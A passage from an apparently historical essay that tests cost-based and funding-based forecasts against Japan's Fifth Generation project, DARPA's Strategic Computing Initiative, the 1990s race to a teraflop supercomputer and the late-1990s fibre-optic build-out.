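Some of the people who knew the work best thought this verdict unfair. In *Evaluation Report on the FGCS Project* (1992), Wolfgang Bibel, a German logic researcher who admits that he sympathised with the project from the start, writes that the verdict depends on who is judging. An accountant who checked the results against the plan would find the core milestones met. An economist would have to call the project "a total failure", since its economic impact so far was probably close to zero. Bibel preferred to ask what the world would have lacked without the project, and by that test he judged it an outstanding success.

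His best evidence is that hundreds of young Japanese researchers learned advanced computer science through ICOT and its links with companies and universities, and that their work began to appear regularly in international journals. The New York Times also counted this training as a benefit and estimated that hundreds or perhaps thousands of engineers received it. Odagiri and colleagues (1997) argue in *Research Consortia as a Vehicle for Basic Research* that because Japanese researchers rarely changed employers, a temporary institute staffed by people on loan was an effective way to spread knowledge between companies. They considered this spread the project's most important result, but doubted that later projects should copy the arrangement.

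Bibel also thought the economic effects would probably be enormous in the long run. Logic programming has not produced such effects. Parallel computing became normal, as ICOT had hoped, but the AI systems of the 2020s run on neural networks that learn from data, not on rules that experts write.

More broadly, Garvey argues that critics judged the project by goals they had given it themselves. The project had no plans for commercial products, much less for dominating the world economy. American experts presented it as an economic threat, then called it a failure when the threat did not materialise. Few of them applied the same test to the programmes that Western governments had launched in response. In a later article in the *Pacific Historical Review*, Garvey describes the Fifth Generation as open, international and aimed at public goods, and as the first large national AI project free of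 military influence and corporate profit motives. Nakamura and Shibuya (1996), in *Japan's technology policy*, also argue that industrial competitiveness was never its goal.

Garvey is right that American writers added the goal of world domination, but the promise of computers that would handle knowledge intelligently came from Japan, and it is fair to hold the project to it. Feigenbaum and McCorduck quote Japanese planning documents in which the project was to give the country "bargaining power", help raise productivity in farming, fishing and services, and bring progress towards automatic translation and intelligent robots. Warren, who admired the project, calls the original plan "rather broad and fuzzy", with some apparently grandiose objectives. Bibel says that the first report included a vision of knowledge engineering for political reasons, and that the public mistook it for the final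 target.

Fuchi seems to have accepted part of the criticism. He told the New York Times that people had called the project reckless ten years earlier, and that they now complained because "we have failed to achieve such grand goals".

### Verdict on the two arguments

The Japanese government funded the Fifth Generation project with about half the yen that foreign readers had been led to expect, and companies contributed no cash for research. The project was built within the planned ten years and met the lower end of its speed target, but it missed its wider aim of making computers intelligent. By 1992 it had produced almost no commercial return, though payback does not apply to a state research programme.

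The project does little to test the cost-based argument, because its price was modest for a rich government and the best-known doubters did not rely on that argument. A forecaster who dismissed the project as unaffordable would have been wrong.

Those who argued from the project's funding correctly predicted that Japan would build the machines, but they were wrong that the machines would give it leadership in computing. They also counted money that the companies had never committed. Feigenbaum and McCorduck could reply that fast hardware without useful applications was not the partial success they had in mind, but this would concede McCarthy's point, since the money bought the part that engineers already knew how to do. McCarthy was right about both the machines and the wider aims, and he based his forecast on which parts of the plan still depended on discoveries.

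## The US Strategic Computing Initiative, 1983–1993

In 1983 the Defense Advanced Research Projects Agency (DARPA), which funds high-risk research for the Pentagon, won money from Congress for the Strategic Computing Initiative, a ten-year programme to build intelligent machines. DARPA's managers presented it as an answer to Japan's Fifth Generation project, though they privately thought the Japanese had chosen the wrong approach. The programme cost about $1 billion and produced useful research and a few working systems, but not the general machine intelligence that DARPA had promised.

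### Selling the programme with Japan

*Strategic Computing* (Roland and Shiman, 2002) is the fullest account of the programme. DARPA commissioned the history but withdrew funding before it was finished, and never gave Roland and Shiman full access to DARPA's records.

The idea came from Robert Kahn, who ran DARPA's computing office. In September 1982 he proposed spending $648 to $730 million over six years on chips, supercomputers and AI, on top of DARPA's existing computing budget. Kahn believed all three fields were ready for rapid progress, but he justified the size of the budget by the need to keep ahead of Japan.

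DARPA's director, Robert Cooper, toured the country with Kahn to test the idea. University researchers were enthusiastic, while computer companies showed little interest. Cooper and Kahn also went to Japan and came back thinking the Japanese were far behind in AI and heading in the wrong direction. They still presented Japan as a threat, and Cooper later said, "We trundled out the Japanese as the arch-enemies."

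Congress was already worried, partly because Edward Feigenbaum had testified to a House committee and repeated the warnings from his book. In April 1983 a senior aide to the House Armed Services Committee told Cooper that DARPA seemed indifferent to the Japanese threat. Cooper had asked for $50 million for the first year, and the aide recommended much more. President Reagan signed the funding into law that December.

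Fear of Japan explains why Congress wanted Strategic Computing in particular, and why an aide offered more than DARPA had requested. Reagan's defence build-up also contributed by making new military research easier to fund, as did Cooper's promise to Congress of specific weapons. The price explains little. Reagan had asked for an extra $32.6 billion in the 1982 defence budget alone, so Congress could easily afford $50 million, but it could also have afforded hundreds of other projects. The technical case doesn't explain much either, since few members of Congress could judge it and the industry that knew the technology was lukewarm. A forecaster trying to predict the grant would have learned more from how Congress saw the Japanese project than from whether that project was likely to work.

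### Replies in Texas, Britain and Europe

American computer and chip companies also reacted, founding the Microelectronics and Computer Technology Corporation (MCC) in Austin, Texas, in 1983 to share long-term research. Roland and Shiman put the investment at $300 million over eight years. Member companies joined and left, and the board voted to dissolve MCC in 2000.

Britain's Alvey Programme began in 1983 with a budget of about £350 million over five years. The government paid £200 million and industry paid the rest. The programme got universities and companies working together, but the government declined to fund a successor on the same scale.

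The European Community launched ESPRIT in 1984 with 1.5 billion European currency units for the first five years, half from the Community and half from the participants. It continued through several more phases until 1998, but Europe's computer makers did not catch up with their American and Japanese rivals.

These sponsors had different budgets, politics and technical plans, yet all found money within about two years. That is better evidence that rivalry predicts funding than the American case alone. However, their shared rival was Japanese industry as a whole. Japan had recently overtaken the United States in memory chips, so the Fifth Generation project probably focused an existing fear.

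### Four layers on one timetable

The plan, DARPA's *Strategic Computing* (1983), shows the programme as a pyramid. On a base of networks, research computers and design tools, DARPA would first develop faster chips. The chips would go into parallel computers, which would run AI software for vision, speech, language and expert reasoning. At the top, three military demonstrations would put the software to use:

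| Demonstration | Intended task | Computing required |
|---|---|---|
| Autonomous land vehicle | Scout up to 50 km across country at up to 60 km/h | 6,500 rules, with 7,000 rule applications per second, plus 10 to 100 billion instructions per second for vision |
| Pilot's associate | Monitor the aircraft, advise on tactics and converse with the pilot | Several thousand rules for basic flight systems alone, at perhaps 100 times the existing speed |
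| Naval battle management | Predict enemy moves, compare options and write battle plans for a carrier group | 20,000 rules and 10 billion instructions per second |

The rules belonged to expert systems. One might tell the vehicle to slow down when the road bends, and another to look for a new route when something blocks the way. Existing systems had about 2,000 rules and applied 50 to 100 of them per second. Applying a single rule could take tens of thousands of computer instructions. Even at 10,000 instructions each, applying 7,000 rules per second would require 70 million instructions per second, about twice the speed of the most powerful conventional computers of 1983. Vision would need at least 250 times the computing power of those machines. All this equipment had to fit into 15 cubic feet and use less than a kilowatt.

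The vehicle therefore needed better AI software, the software needed parallel computers to run fast enough, and the computers needed better chips to fit inside the vehicle. DARPA interlocked the timetables for all these layers and started the demonstrations at the same time as the research they relied on. Observers worried at the time that one early delay would spread through the whole pyramid (Salisbury 2020, *A Cautionary Tale on Ambitious Feats of AI*). If each of the four layers had an 80 percent chance of arriving on time when the layers below it had done so, a demonstration would have had only a 41 percent chance of arriving on time. Even 80 percent was generous, because the work depended on "technological breakthroughs", according to a July 1983 draft of the plan.

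Kahn had argued against such a timetable because he thought nobody could schedule discoveries. He wanted to fund the underlying research and let the applications follow. Cooper insisted on applications with dates because he had to sell the programme to Congress. Good Science Project's *The Autonomous Land Vehicle, Pilot's Associate, and Battle Management* suggests that Cooper, too, understood how uncertain the research was, but thought he needed this kind of pitch to get a larger computing budget. The promises that helped win the money also made the plan more likely to miss its own goals.

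In a December 1984 review for the Pentagon, Fred Brooks, who had led IBM's System/360 project, and Robert Everett, who had worked on SAGE, both doubted that AI was as ready as DARPA claimed. Everett thought the military needed a better understanding of its problems more than it needed faster computers. Brooks recommended powerful small computers, which the commercial market was already improving. Roland and Shiman credit him with foreseeing an important development that the programme missed.

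### A billion dollars, more slowly than planned

DARPA planned to spend $50 million in fiscal year 1984, $95 million in 1985 and $150 million in 1986. It left the later years open, but its estimate of about $600 million for the first five years implies roughly $150 million a year in 1987 and 1988. Funding followed this plan at first. The journalist Lloyd Schwartz reported that it would rise from $50 million to $95 million in fiscal 1985.

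At the end of 1985, Congress cut Pentagon research to reduce the budget deficit, and Salisbury reports that DARPA as a whole lost $47.5 million. Soon afterwards, the Gramm-Rudman-Hollings Act imposed automatic cuts of $11.7 billion across the government for 1986, half of them from the Pentagon. Reagan exempted his missile-defence programme, the Strategic Defense Initiative, so other military research absorbed more of the loss.

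Roland and Shiman never found an official account of what Strategic Computing cost. Roland later made a freedom-of-information request and received lists of payments from 1983 to 1993 that add up to $1,000,417,775.68. This total is inexact because the lists do not show whether the sums were commitments or actual spending. Money for secret programmes also passed in and out of the budget, though a former DARPA official guessed that these flows roughly cancelled out. The total averages about $100 million a year over ten years, two-thirds of the level planned for 1986.

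Fear of Japan had helped win this money but did not protect it from the cuts, and by 1990 the argument had become a liability. Several agencies that wanted a new programme in high-performance computing agreed to stress the country's need for it and avoid talk of competitiveness, which would sound like industrial policy to President Bush's advisers. The White House eventually requested $638 million for that work in fiscal 1992. Rivalry can help win public money, but only while the people who control the budget accept it as a reason to spend.

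### How far the demonstrations got

The aerospace company Martin Marietta built the autonomous land vehicle, an eight-ton machine that it tested near Denver. The vehicle had great difficulty detecting the road. *ARPA and SCI*, an online review of Roland and Shiman's book, quotes their description of a vision system whose performance changed from one test to the next. Shadows, asphalt patches and dirt on the road confused it, as did the low autumn sun glittering on pebbles in the tarmac.

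The vehicle still met its targets for 1987. In the demonstration that November, it reached 20 km/h, averaged 14 km/h and steered around plastic bins at up to 8 km/h. A few months earlier, using software from a team at Hughes, it had become the first autonomous vehicle to choose and drive its own route across open country.

A review panel visited the site the day after the November demonstration. One member, Takeo Kanade of Carnegie Mellon University, called the programme "too much demo-driven". He thought Martin Marietta spent much of its effort looking for existing techniques that would get it through the next demonstration, when it should have been combining the new research that DARPA was funding. That was a natural response to the timetable, since untested software was more likely to fail and a public failure would have been embarrassing.

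DARPA dropped the remaining milestones and offered the vehicle to researchers as a test bed, but few wanted it. The first phase had cost more than $13 million, and the army, the expected customer, had shown little interest. One officer, who didn't understand that the vehicle was an experiment, complained that it was huge, slow and painted white. DARPA cancelled the project in April 1988, when the vehicle's top speed was still a third of the original goal.

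The pilot's associate produced some useful components, but support ended before it became the planned intelligent assistant. The naval battle management project did best, giving the navy two expert systems for planning and analysis. The Pacific Fleet used the test version like a working system and helped DARPA improve it. The navy's involvement probably helped, but the task was also better suited to the technology. Expert systems worked quite well for planning, while no one had a reliable method for computer vision.

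### A failure, or useful research with the wrong name?

Roland and Shiman conclude that the programme failed "for want of connection". DARPA wanted a general-purpose expert system to serve all three demonstrations, but its contractors never produced one, and most of the new technology never reached the projects waiting for it. Successive managers tried at least eight different ways of running the programme. Roland and Shiman still think DARPA probably spent the money at least as well as other government research programmes did. They describe the programme as a pot of money that funded computing research rather than a coordinated attempt to build intelligent machines.

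Salisbury is more critical. She accepts that speech recognition and language processing made real progress, but argues that such advances were small relative to the original goals and the amount spent. She also quotes a 1984 critique by Severo Ornstein and co-authors, who saw in the plan "ordinary naivete, unwarranted optimism" and the exaggeration common in scientific proposals.

*ARPA and SCI* rates the results more highly and disputes the reason for the failure. It argues that the changes of management mattered little, because robots and expert systems needed computing power and methods that nobody had in the 1980s. The evidence mostly supports this explanation. Thinking Machines and others did build parallel computers, but the expert systems could not make good use of them. Adding rules made the systems harder to manage without making them generally intelligent, and better coordination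 would not have solved that. But management did affect how DARPA used the money, as the land vehicle shows.

Much of the remaining disagreement is about the programme's purpose. Roland and Shiman quote a participant at a 1985 conference who said, "Strategic Computing is already a success. We've got the money." The programme did succeed for researchers who wanted funding, but it failed to produce the machine intelligence that DARPA had asked Congress to pay for.

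DARPA never had to defend the result in public. It wrote a plan for a second phase but did not release it, and Salisbury notes that no annual report or congressional testimony mentioned the programme after 1988. Roland and Shiman write that "only the accountants noticed" when the programme formally ended in June 1993.

### DART and the question of credit

The strongest claim for a later payoff concerns DART, a planning tool that helped the US military organise transport and supplies for the 1991 Gulf War. DART grew out of the programme's progress in planning software and was not one of the three original demonstrations. Roland and Shiman repeat a claim that its contribution to the war justified everything the programme had spent on AI. *ARPA and SCI* goes further and says DART saved more than the whole programme cost. The review also quotes a 2002 article in which Victor Reis, DARPA's director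 at the time of the war, says that DART repaid 30 years of the agency's AI investment within months.

The three sums are very different, and the largest comes from the head of the agency that had paid for the research. According to the review, even a saving that large might mainly reflect how expensive wars are or how inefficient the Pentagon's planning had been. A fair estimate would also need to compare DART with whatever the military would have used without it. The programme deserves some credit for a useful tool, but these claims are too weak to show that it paid for itself.

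The programme's connection to driverless cars is more distant. Carnegie Mellon's research vehicle, Navlab, began as part of the programme and outlived the Denver vehicle. *ARPA and SCI* links this work to DARPA's later races for driverless vehicles, and those races to Waymo's robotaxis. The connection is plausible, but important parts of the technology came from elsewhere. Roland and Shiman report that the second Navlab, which reached 62 miles per hour on the highway, used neural networks, an approach that Strategic Computing had discounted. The third Navlab ran on an off-the-shelf laptop.

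Strategic Computing contributed more clearly to speech recognition. The National Research Council reports that DARPA resumed large-scale funding for the field in 1984 as part of the programme, and introduced yearly tests that spread the best methods quickly. Dragon Systems won the first of several DARPA contracts in 1986, and in 1997 released a dictation program with a vocabulary of 23,000 words. But Dragon's founders had developed their statistical method at Carnegie Mellon in the early 1970s, under an earlier DARPA project, and then worked on it at IBM, so Strategic Computing helped turn an existing idea into a product.

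The programme also expanded MOSIS, a service that made experimental chips cheaply for students and researchers, though DARPA had started it before 1983. The internet does not belong on the list, because the manager of DARPA's network research kept it out of the programme until the late 1980s.

### Verdict on the two arguments

Congress funded Strategic Computing, though more slowly than DARPA had planned. Contractors built parts of all three demonstrations, but only battle management came close to achieving its purpose. The programme did not achieve its main aim of general machine intelligence. Payback again does not apply.

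The Strategic Computing Initiative offers little support for the cost-based argument. The programme was cheap by Pentagon standards, and its best-known critics objected more to the technology and timetable than to the price. Cost mattered only later, when Congress cut spending across the government for reasons unrelated to the programme's results.

The funding-based argument correctly predicted a decade of research but not its results. Spending $1 billion could not ensure that four uncertain technologies would be ready in the right order, and the timetable that had helped win the money pushed engineers towards safe demonstrations. As with the Fifth Generation, the parts that already worked were a better guide to what the programme would achieve. In 1983 expert systems could already solve narrow planning problems, and the programme produced its most useful military tools in planning.

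## The race to a teraflop: custom supercomputers against mass-market chips

DARPA had spent part of the Strategic Computing money on parallel computers, and around 1990 the US government set a new goal for these machines of one teraflop, or a trillion floating-point operations per second. Floating-point operations are the arithmetic that scientific programs do on numbers with fractional parts. Some companies tried to reach a teraflop with processors they designed themselves, while others linked hundreds or thousands of ordinary microprocessors. Intel reached it first, in December 1996, using processors it also sold for desktop computers.

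### Why volume matters

Designing a processor costs roughly the same whether the maker sells a thousand or ten million. If the design costs $100 million, a company that sells 10 million chips has to recover $10 on each, while a company that sells 1,000 special computers has to recover $100,000 on each. The first company can also pay for a better chip much sooner. This is the advantage of commodity hardware, meaning chips and machines that companies make for a mass market and that buyers then use for something else.

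A custom machine can still start well ahead, because its designers can leave out everything its one task doesn't need. Suppose it offers ten times the price-performance of commodity hardware, meaning ten times as much computation per dollar. If commodity price-performance doubles every 18 months and the custom design stays the same, the lead shrinks quickly:

| Years on sale | Commodity computation per dollar | Custom machine's advantage |
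|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 10 times |
| 1.5 | 2 | 5 times |
| 3 | 4 | 2.5 times |
| 4.5 | 8 | 1.25 times |
| 6 | 16 | None (0.6 times) |

Bell (1992), in *Ultracomputers*, put the improvement in microprocessor speed at 60 percent a year, which is a doubling about every 18 months. At that rate, a tenfold lead lasts about 3.3 doublings, or just under five years. Bell also put the development time of a traditional supercomputer at four to five years. A design that was ten times faster than the chips on sale when work began could therefore lose nearly all of its lead before the first customer received a machine.

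### The end of the Lisp machine

Companies that built computers for AI software ran into this problem in the late 1980s. Symbolics, Lisp Machine Incorporated and Texas Instruments sold workstations built to run the AI language Lisp, along with advanced programming tools. *Implications for AI Research* (Senator, 2026) states that these companies made the machines in small numbers, mainly for research laboratories. Sun and Apollo sold general-purpose workstations to a much larger market at far lower prices, and the Lisp machines could not compete.

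Demand for Lisp machines was also falling, because most buyers wanted them for expert systems, which turned out to be unreliable outside their narrow subjects and expensive to maintain. The software that survived moved to cheaper computers. IntelliCorp, for example, converted its expert-system tool to run on PCs. Price-performance explains why the remaining customers chose ordinary machines, but not why there were fewer customers.

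Investment gave no warning of the collapse. Senator cites typical estimates of about $1 billion for commercial investment in expert systems in 1985 alone.

### Thinking Machines and its government buyers

The best-known maker of custom parallel computers was Thinking Machines, a company near Boston. Its founders included Danny Hillis, a graduate student at MIT who had designed a computer with 64,000 simple processors that all carried out the same instruction at once. Taubes (1995) writes in *The Rise and Fall of Thinking Machines* that the company started in 1983 with $16 million from private investors and no business plan. DARPA gave it a $4.5 million contract the next year.

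The first Connection Machine, the CM-1, cost $5 million. It could not run Fortran, the standard language of scientific computing, or do floating-point arithmetic. Thinking Machines sold seven, most of them with DARPA subsidies. The CM-2 of 1986 fixed both faults by adding floating-point processors. Many of its first customers did most of their work on these more conventional processors and ignored the 64,000 simple ones that made the design unusual.

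Thinking Machines made its first profit in 1989, earning $700,000 on revenue of $45 million. Its chief executive, Sheryl Handler, soon signed a ten-year lease on its headquarters at $6 million a year. In 1990 sales reached about $65 million, and the company led the market for parallel supercomputers.

By then rivals were linking smaller numbers of the powerful, cheap microprocessors found in workstations. Hillis accepted the same approach for the next model, the CM-5, after 18 months of internal argument. When the company announced the machine in October 1991, it was slower than the CM-2. Some customers received older chips because the new ones were not ready.

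Two months earlier, the Wall Street Journal had reported that DARPA had subsidised sales of about 24 Connection Machines, sometimes paying the whole price. The subsidies totalled $55 million, which Taubes puts at a fifth of the revenue the company had ever earned. The Bush administration ended the arrangement. Thinking Machines lost $17 million in 1992 and filed for bankruptcy in August 1994. It re-emerged as a small firm selling software for its former competitors' computers.

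The CM-5 was a better computer than this history suggests. *Supercomputers* (Bell, 2014) records that a CM-5 at Los Alamos led the first Top500 list of the world's fastest machines in June 1993, at 60 gigaflops, or 0.06 teraflops.

The usual explanation for the bankruptcy was that the end of the Cold War had cut science funding. Taubes rejects this and blames the managers, who neglected business customers even after American Express bought two machines. The two explanations are more compatible than he allows, because DARPA's support had let the company put off finding a natural market, and the company had little time left to find one when that support ended. "Our charter was to build an interesting machine," recalled Lew Tucker, one of the company's research directors.

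### Bell's forecast of a cheaper teraflop

In August 1992, when Thinking Machines was still selling the CM-5 as a route to a teraflop, Gordon Bell argued in an article subtitled "A Teraflop Before Its Time" that nobody should buy a teraflop computer yet. Bell had been the architect of Digital Equipment's VAX, one of the most successful computers of its time, and had later overseen computing research at the National Science Foundation.

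Thinking Machines and Intel were already offering computers of that size. Bell compared their prices with what he expected three years later:

| Machine | Price | Peak speed | Peak flops per dollar |
|---|---|---|---|
| Largest CM-5 | $480 million | About 2 teraflops | 4,300 |
| Special Intel Paragon, for delivery in late 1993 | $300 million | 1.8 teraflops | 6,000 |
| Bell's forecast for 1995 | $30–40 million | 1 teraflop | 25,000 |

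Bell's forecast was a simple extrapolation. In 1992, a parallel machine with a peak speed of around 100 gigaflops cost about $30 million, the usual price of a supercomputer. Bell expected chips to become four times faster by 1995 and competition to halve prices. Together, these changes would provide about 800 gigaflops for the same money, close to a teraflop.

Bell also wanted to wait because few programs could use so many processors at once. Almost every program has some steps that must run one after another. Suppose a calculation takes 1,000 seconds on one processor, and one of those seconds is sequential work. On 1,000 processors, the other 999 seconds of work take about one second, so the whole calculation takes about two. It runs about 500 times faster, and half of the computer's capacity is wasted. Even that speedup requires 99.9 percent of the work to be parallel. Bell wanted the government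 to spend its money on training and software until scientists could write such programs.

He also opposed government funding of computer designs, which he called "state" computers. He believed that companies living on such funding could not survive in a real market and that they took early customers away from privately financed competitors. He thought government laboratories should be demanding customers and choose machines by testing them on their own work.

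The Independent described Bell's solution, to wait and see, as simple but requiring "considerable courage". A laboratory that waited would have had nothing to show for several years, and an agency running a teraflop programme would have found it hard to tell Congress that the best plan was to buy nothing.

Bell advised against the $300 million purchase, which he called foolish, and forecast a price and a date for a cheaper machine. Later events could test that forecast. Although his argument was based on cost, he did not claim that the government could not afford the purchase or would refuse to pay for it.

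### The wager with Hillis

Bell and Hillis also bet on which kind of computer would be doing more of the world's scientific work by the end of 1995. Bell chose traditional supercomputers, in which a few very fast processors share one memory, and Hillis chose massively parallel machines. They agreed to measure the work in floating-point operations per month. The magazine Upside reported in January 1996 that Hillis had paid, according to *IBM and Amdahl* (Miya, 1998).

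The bet depended on how fast customers would switch, not on which design was cheaper. Scientists had spent almost 20 years writing programs for traditional supercomputers and would have had to rewrite them to switch. But Hillis was right about which way the market would move. *What's Next in High-Performance Computing* (Bell and Gray, 2002) put traditional supercomputers at only 10 percent of the market in 2001. The Cray T90 of 1995 was the last of the main American line. Its largest version cost about $39 million and had a peak speed of about 60 gigaflops, and by Bell's later account, Cray delivered only one.

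### ASCI Red

In the 1990s the US Department of Energy, which looks after the country's nuclear weapons, needed to check ageing warheads without exploding any. It planned to simulate them through a ten-year programme called the Accelerated Strategic Computing Initiative (ASCI), organised by Victor Reis, who had run DARPA during the Gulf War. In September 1995 the department ordered the programme's first machine, ASCI Red, from Intel for Sandia National Laboratories in New Mexico.

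Intel built the computer from 9,072 Pentium Pro processors, a high-end version of the chip in most PCs. Intel's *One Trillion-Operations-Per-Second!* (1996) announced that the computer had reached 1.06 teraflops, beating the previous record of 0.37. According to the Los Angeles Times (1996), Intel used 7,264 of the processors for that run because the machine was not yet complete.

Route Fifty's *DOE picks Intel to Build teraflops machine* (1995) put the machine's price at $46 million, while Sandia National Laboratories' *Sandia Putting Expertise in Advanced Software Applications into Teraflops Supercomputer* described a $55 million development contract, which may include work beyond the hardware. With a peak speed of 1.8 teraflops, the machine cost between $25 and $31 million per peak teraflop. Bell had forecast $30 to $40 million, so he was either right or slightly too high.

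Bell had expected an affordable teraflop by the end of 1995, but it came a year later. In *1995 Observations on Supercomputing Alternatives* (Bell, 1996), written while Intel was still building ASCI Red, he reviewed his forecast and said he had predicted 1995, "or by mid-1996 at the latest". ASCI Red did not run at full speed until after the later date.

Bell's forecast was also for peak speed, which no real program reaches. Intel set its record on Linpack, a test that solves a very large set of linear equations and suits parallel computers unusually well. The complete machine ran Linpack at 1.34 teraflops, which works out to $34 to $41 million per teraflop. Bell estimated that large scientific programs typically ran at a quarter to half of the Linpack rate.

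Intel's own prices are the best evidence for waiting. In 1992 it offered 1.8 peak teraflops for $300 million, with delivery in late 1993. About three years after that delivery date, it supplied the same peak speed for $46 to $55 million. A laboratory that took the earlier offer would have paid five to seven times as much to get the machine three years sooner, when few scientists had programs that could use it.

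Government officials remembered the goal as much less certain than Bell had thought. Oil IT Journal's *Father Christmas visits the DOE* (1997) quotes Hazel O'Leary, the energy secretary, saying that four years earlier it was "not clear how or even if" anyone could build such a computer. O'Leary was announcing a success and had reason to stress the difficulty, but a doubtful official in 1992 could have found a fairly accurate price in Bell's article.

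Bell was less accurate about designs and companies. He had called a Kendall Square Research machine, whose processors all shared one memory, the most likely model for future parallel computers. By 1996 that company had gone bankrupt too, and he conceded that separate computers joined by a fast network would remain the standard. His caution about reaching a petaflop, or a thousand teraflops, proved more accurate. In 1992 he thought it unlikely that a machine costing under $500 million would do so before 2001. He expected better chips, better packaging and competition to bring at most about a fiftyfold improvement over 1995, and he could not see where the remaining factor of 20 would come from. An IBM machine reached a petaflop in May 2008.

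### Who paid for the cheap chips

ASCI Red was a custom computer built with mass-market processors. Intel and the Department of Energy spent almost two years on hardware and software to make thousands of these processors work together. The machine also needed its own fast network. Bell had estimated that sending one message over Ethernet, the ordinary office network, took at least a thousandth of a second, in which time a 100-megaflop computer could have done 100,000 operations. If processors had to exchange results constantly over a network that slow, most of them would spend their time waiting.

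The state funded the ASCI programme, which cost $5.2 billion by the account Bell cites, about a hundred times the price of its first computer, ASCI Red. Much of the programme's effort went into software. Private companies had made the processor cheap, but none of them had an obvious reason to buy 9,000 and link them together. According to Bell's history, the fastest computers in the world all had government support from ASCI Red onwards.

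DARPA helped pay for the custom processors of the early Connection Machines, and the Department of Energy paid for a computer made from Intel's desktop chips. Both had government money, so that cannot explain why they turned out so differently. The hardware explains part of the difference, because Intel could recover most of its processor's design cost from PC buyers. The customer's needs also mattered. DARPA subsidised machines for laboratories that might not find a use for them, while the Department of Energy was buying for its own work. The department had long relied on supercomputers to design nuclear weapons, according to the National Research Council.

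That is close to the role Bell recommended for government in 1992, although a development contract went further than he wanted. He later called ASCI a critical and successful programme.

Companies that used cheap chips could still fail. In his 2014 history, Bell counts nearly 50 firms that started and failed between about 1983 and 1993 while trying to build a better supercomputer, and several of them used standard microprocessors. Any competitor could buy the same chips, so most of the savings probably went to customers.

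### Beowulf clusters

At the low end, scientists could do without a supercomputer company. In 1994 Thomas Sterling and Donald Becker assembled Beowulf, a software package for turning ordinary PCs into a parallel computer. A laboratory bought the PCs, connected them with Ethernet switches and installed Linux. Standard software libraries passed messages between the machines, so one program could run on all of them.

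Because the network was slow, these clusters worked well only when each PC could calculate for a long time before it needed data from the others, for example when a scientist ran the same simulation many times with different starting values. They did badly on problems that needed constant communication, which ASCI Red's special network was designed to handle.

Bell had recommended something similar in 1992. He reported that Lawrence Livermore National Laboratory was spending three times as much on workstations as on supercomputers while using only 15 percent of the workstations' capacity. Beowulf let many more scientists learn parallel programming on hardware their own laboratories could buy, and Bell credits it with helping to establish this kind of computing. Two decades later, AI researchers gained a similar advantage from graphics chips developed for video games.

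### Verdict on the two arguments

Bell's cost-based forecast came close on the price of a teraflop and missed the date by only a year, mainly because he treated the 1992 price of $300 million as temporary and estimated how fast it would fall. A forecaster who used that price to argue that nobody would build a teraflop computer would have looked right until December 1996. Bell's method could not show who would buy the machine, since falling chip prices did not create a customer who needed 9,000 processors.

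The funding-based argument led to the same favourable conclusion about Thinking Machines and ASCI Red, but that conclusion was only half right for Thinking Machines. The company was funded, built its computers and briefly had the fastest one in the world, but its investors probably did not recover their money. ASCI Red was funded and built, and it met its speed target. The question of whether investors recovered their money does not apply to it.

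Evidence of use would have distinguished Thinking Machines from ASCI Red better than the size of the government's commitment. In October 1992, Bell wrote in *Massively Parallel Computers*, "Funding-wise the situation is bright; applications-wise massive parallelism is microscopic." Thinking Machines went bankrupt two years later. The Department of Energy ordered ASCI Red in 1995 for simulations it already knew it had to run.

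## The 1990s fibre-optic build-out and its private investors

In the late 1990s, private investors funded more than a dozen companies that laid long-distance fibre-optic networks across the United States and under the oceans. Because the investors were risking their own money, they had a stronger reason than MITI or DARPA to check whether anyone would use the networks. The technology worked, but customers needed only a small part of the capacity, and most of the companies went bankrupt.

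### Who built the networks and who paid

The Telecommunications Act of 1996 opened American telephone markets to new competitors just as the public was starting to use the internet. Companies including WorldCom, Qwest, Level 3 and Global Crossing built national or international networks. Michael Powell, who chaired the Federal Communications Commission, the US telecoms regulator, later summed up their business model as "Build it and they will come". In *Financial Turmoil in the Telecommunications Marketplace*, Powell (2002) told the Senate that the companies had built nearly identical networks.

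Deseret News' *Economy's slump idles 95% of fiber-optic lines* reported in June 2001 that companies had spent $35 billion in two years on 100 million miles of fibre worldwide. NYU Stern gives about $30 billion and 90 million miles. Both estimates imply around $350 a mile, whereas The Seattle Times' *Fiber-optic lines languish under scarred city streets* (2002) puts the cost of city networks at $1 million a mile or more. The large mileages almost certainly count each of the many glass strands in a cable separately. Digging up a city street also costs far more than laying cable across open country.

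The builders raised money from private investors, banks and the stock market, and some issued junk bonds, which pay high interest because the borrower may well default. They also borrowed from the companies that sold them equipment, an arrangement called vendor financing. Suppose a manufacturer lends a start-up $100 million to buy equipment that cost $60 million to make. The manufacturer can report $100 million in sales and a $40 million profit, although the start-up paid with the manufacturer's own money. If the start-up fails and the manufacturer recovers 14 percent of the loan, or $14 million, it has lost $46 million of the $60 million it spent making the equipment.

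According to eWeek's *Vendor Financing Backfires* (2001), Nortel extended $150 million in credit to NETtel, a small carrier that went bankrupt within the year, and the best bid for NETtel's assets was $21.4 million, about 14 percent of that credit. Nortel had $4.1 billion in credit commitments to customers at the end of 2000. The vendor-financing portfolio of Lucent, the largest American equipment maker, grew to more than $8 billion, according to Treasury & Risk (2002).

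Lucent also offered $2 billion to Winstar, which built wireless connections for businesses, and Cisco offered it another $500 million. Cecelia Ricci, a finance professor, told eWeek that in 2000 she had needed about three hours with Winstar's balance sheet to decide that the company had "absolutely no chance of survival". eWeek published her remark only after Winstar went bankrupt in April 2001, so it is weak evidence that she foresaw the failure, but the lenders had access to the same balance sheet.

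### Doubling every 100 days

The builders justified their spending with a claim that internet traffic was doubling every 100 days. *Wildly Optimistic Data Drove Telecoms to Build Fiber Glut*, a 2002 Wall Street Journal article by Dreazen, traces the claim to UUNet, a WorldCom subsidiary that ran one of the largest internet networks. UUNet's chief scientist gave the figure in a 1997 white paper, and the Commerce Department repeated it in 1998. Dreazen found that WorldCom was the only source for the figure in government reports. People familiar with UUNet said the company routinely counted the capacity of its cables as traffic. WorldCom denied any intent to mislead and said the number had always referred to capacity.

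Andrew Odlyzko, a mathematician at AT&T Labs, used simple arithmetic to show that the claim could not be true. Traffic that doubles every three months grows 16-fold in a year and almost 17 million-fold in six years. The main American internet network carried about 15 terabytes a month at the end of 1994. Odlyzko calculated in *Internet growth* that, at this rate, traffic would have reached about 1.5 million bits per second, day and night, for each of 500 million users by the end of 2000. Most users were online for less than an hour a day, with modems that could send at most 28,000 bits per second.

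Coffman and Odlyzko (2001), in *Growth of the Internet*, estimated what had really happened. The last column below shows what traffic would have been if it had doubled every 100 days from the end of 1994:

| December | Traffic on US internet backbones (terabytes a month) | With doubling every 100 days |
|---|---|---|
| 1994 | 16.3 | 16.3 |
| 1996 | 1,500 | 2,600 |
| 1997 | 2,500–4,000 | 32,000 |
| 1998 | 5,000–8,000 | 400,000 |
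| 1999 | 10,000–16,000 | 5.1 million |
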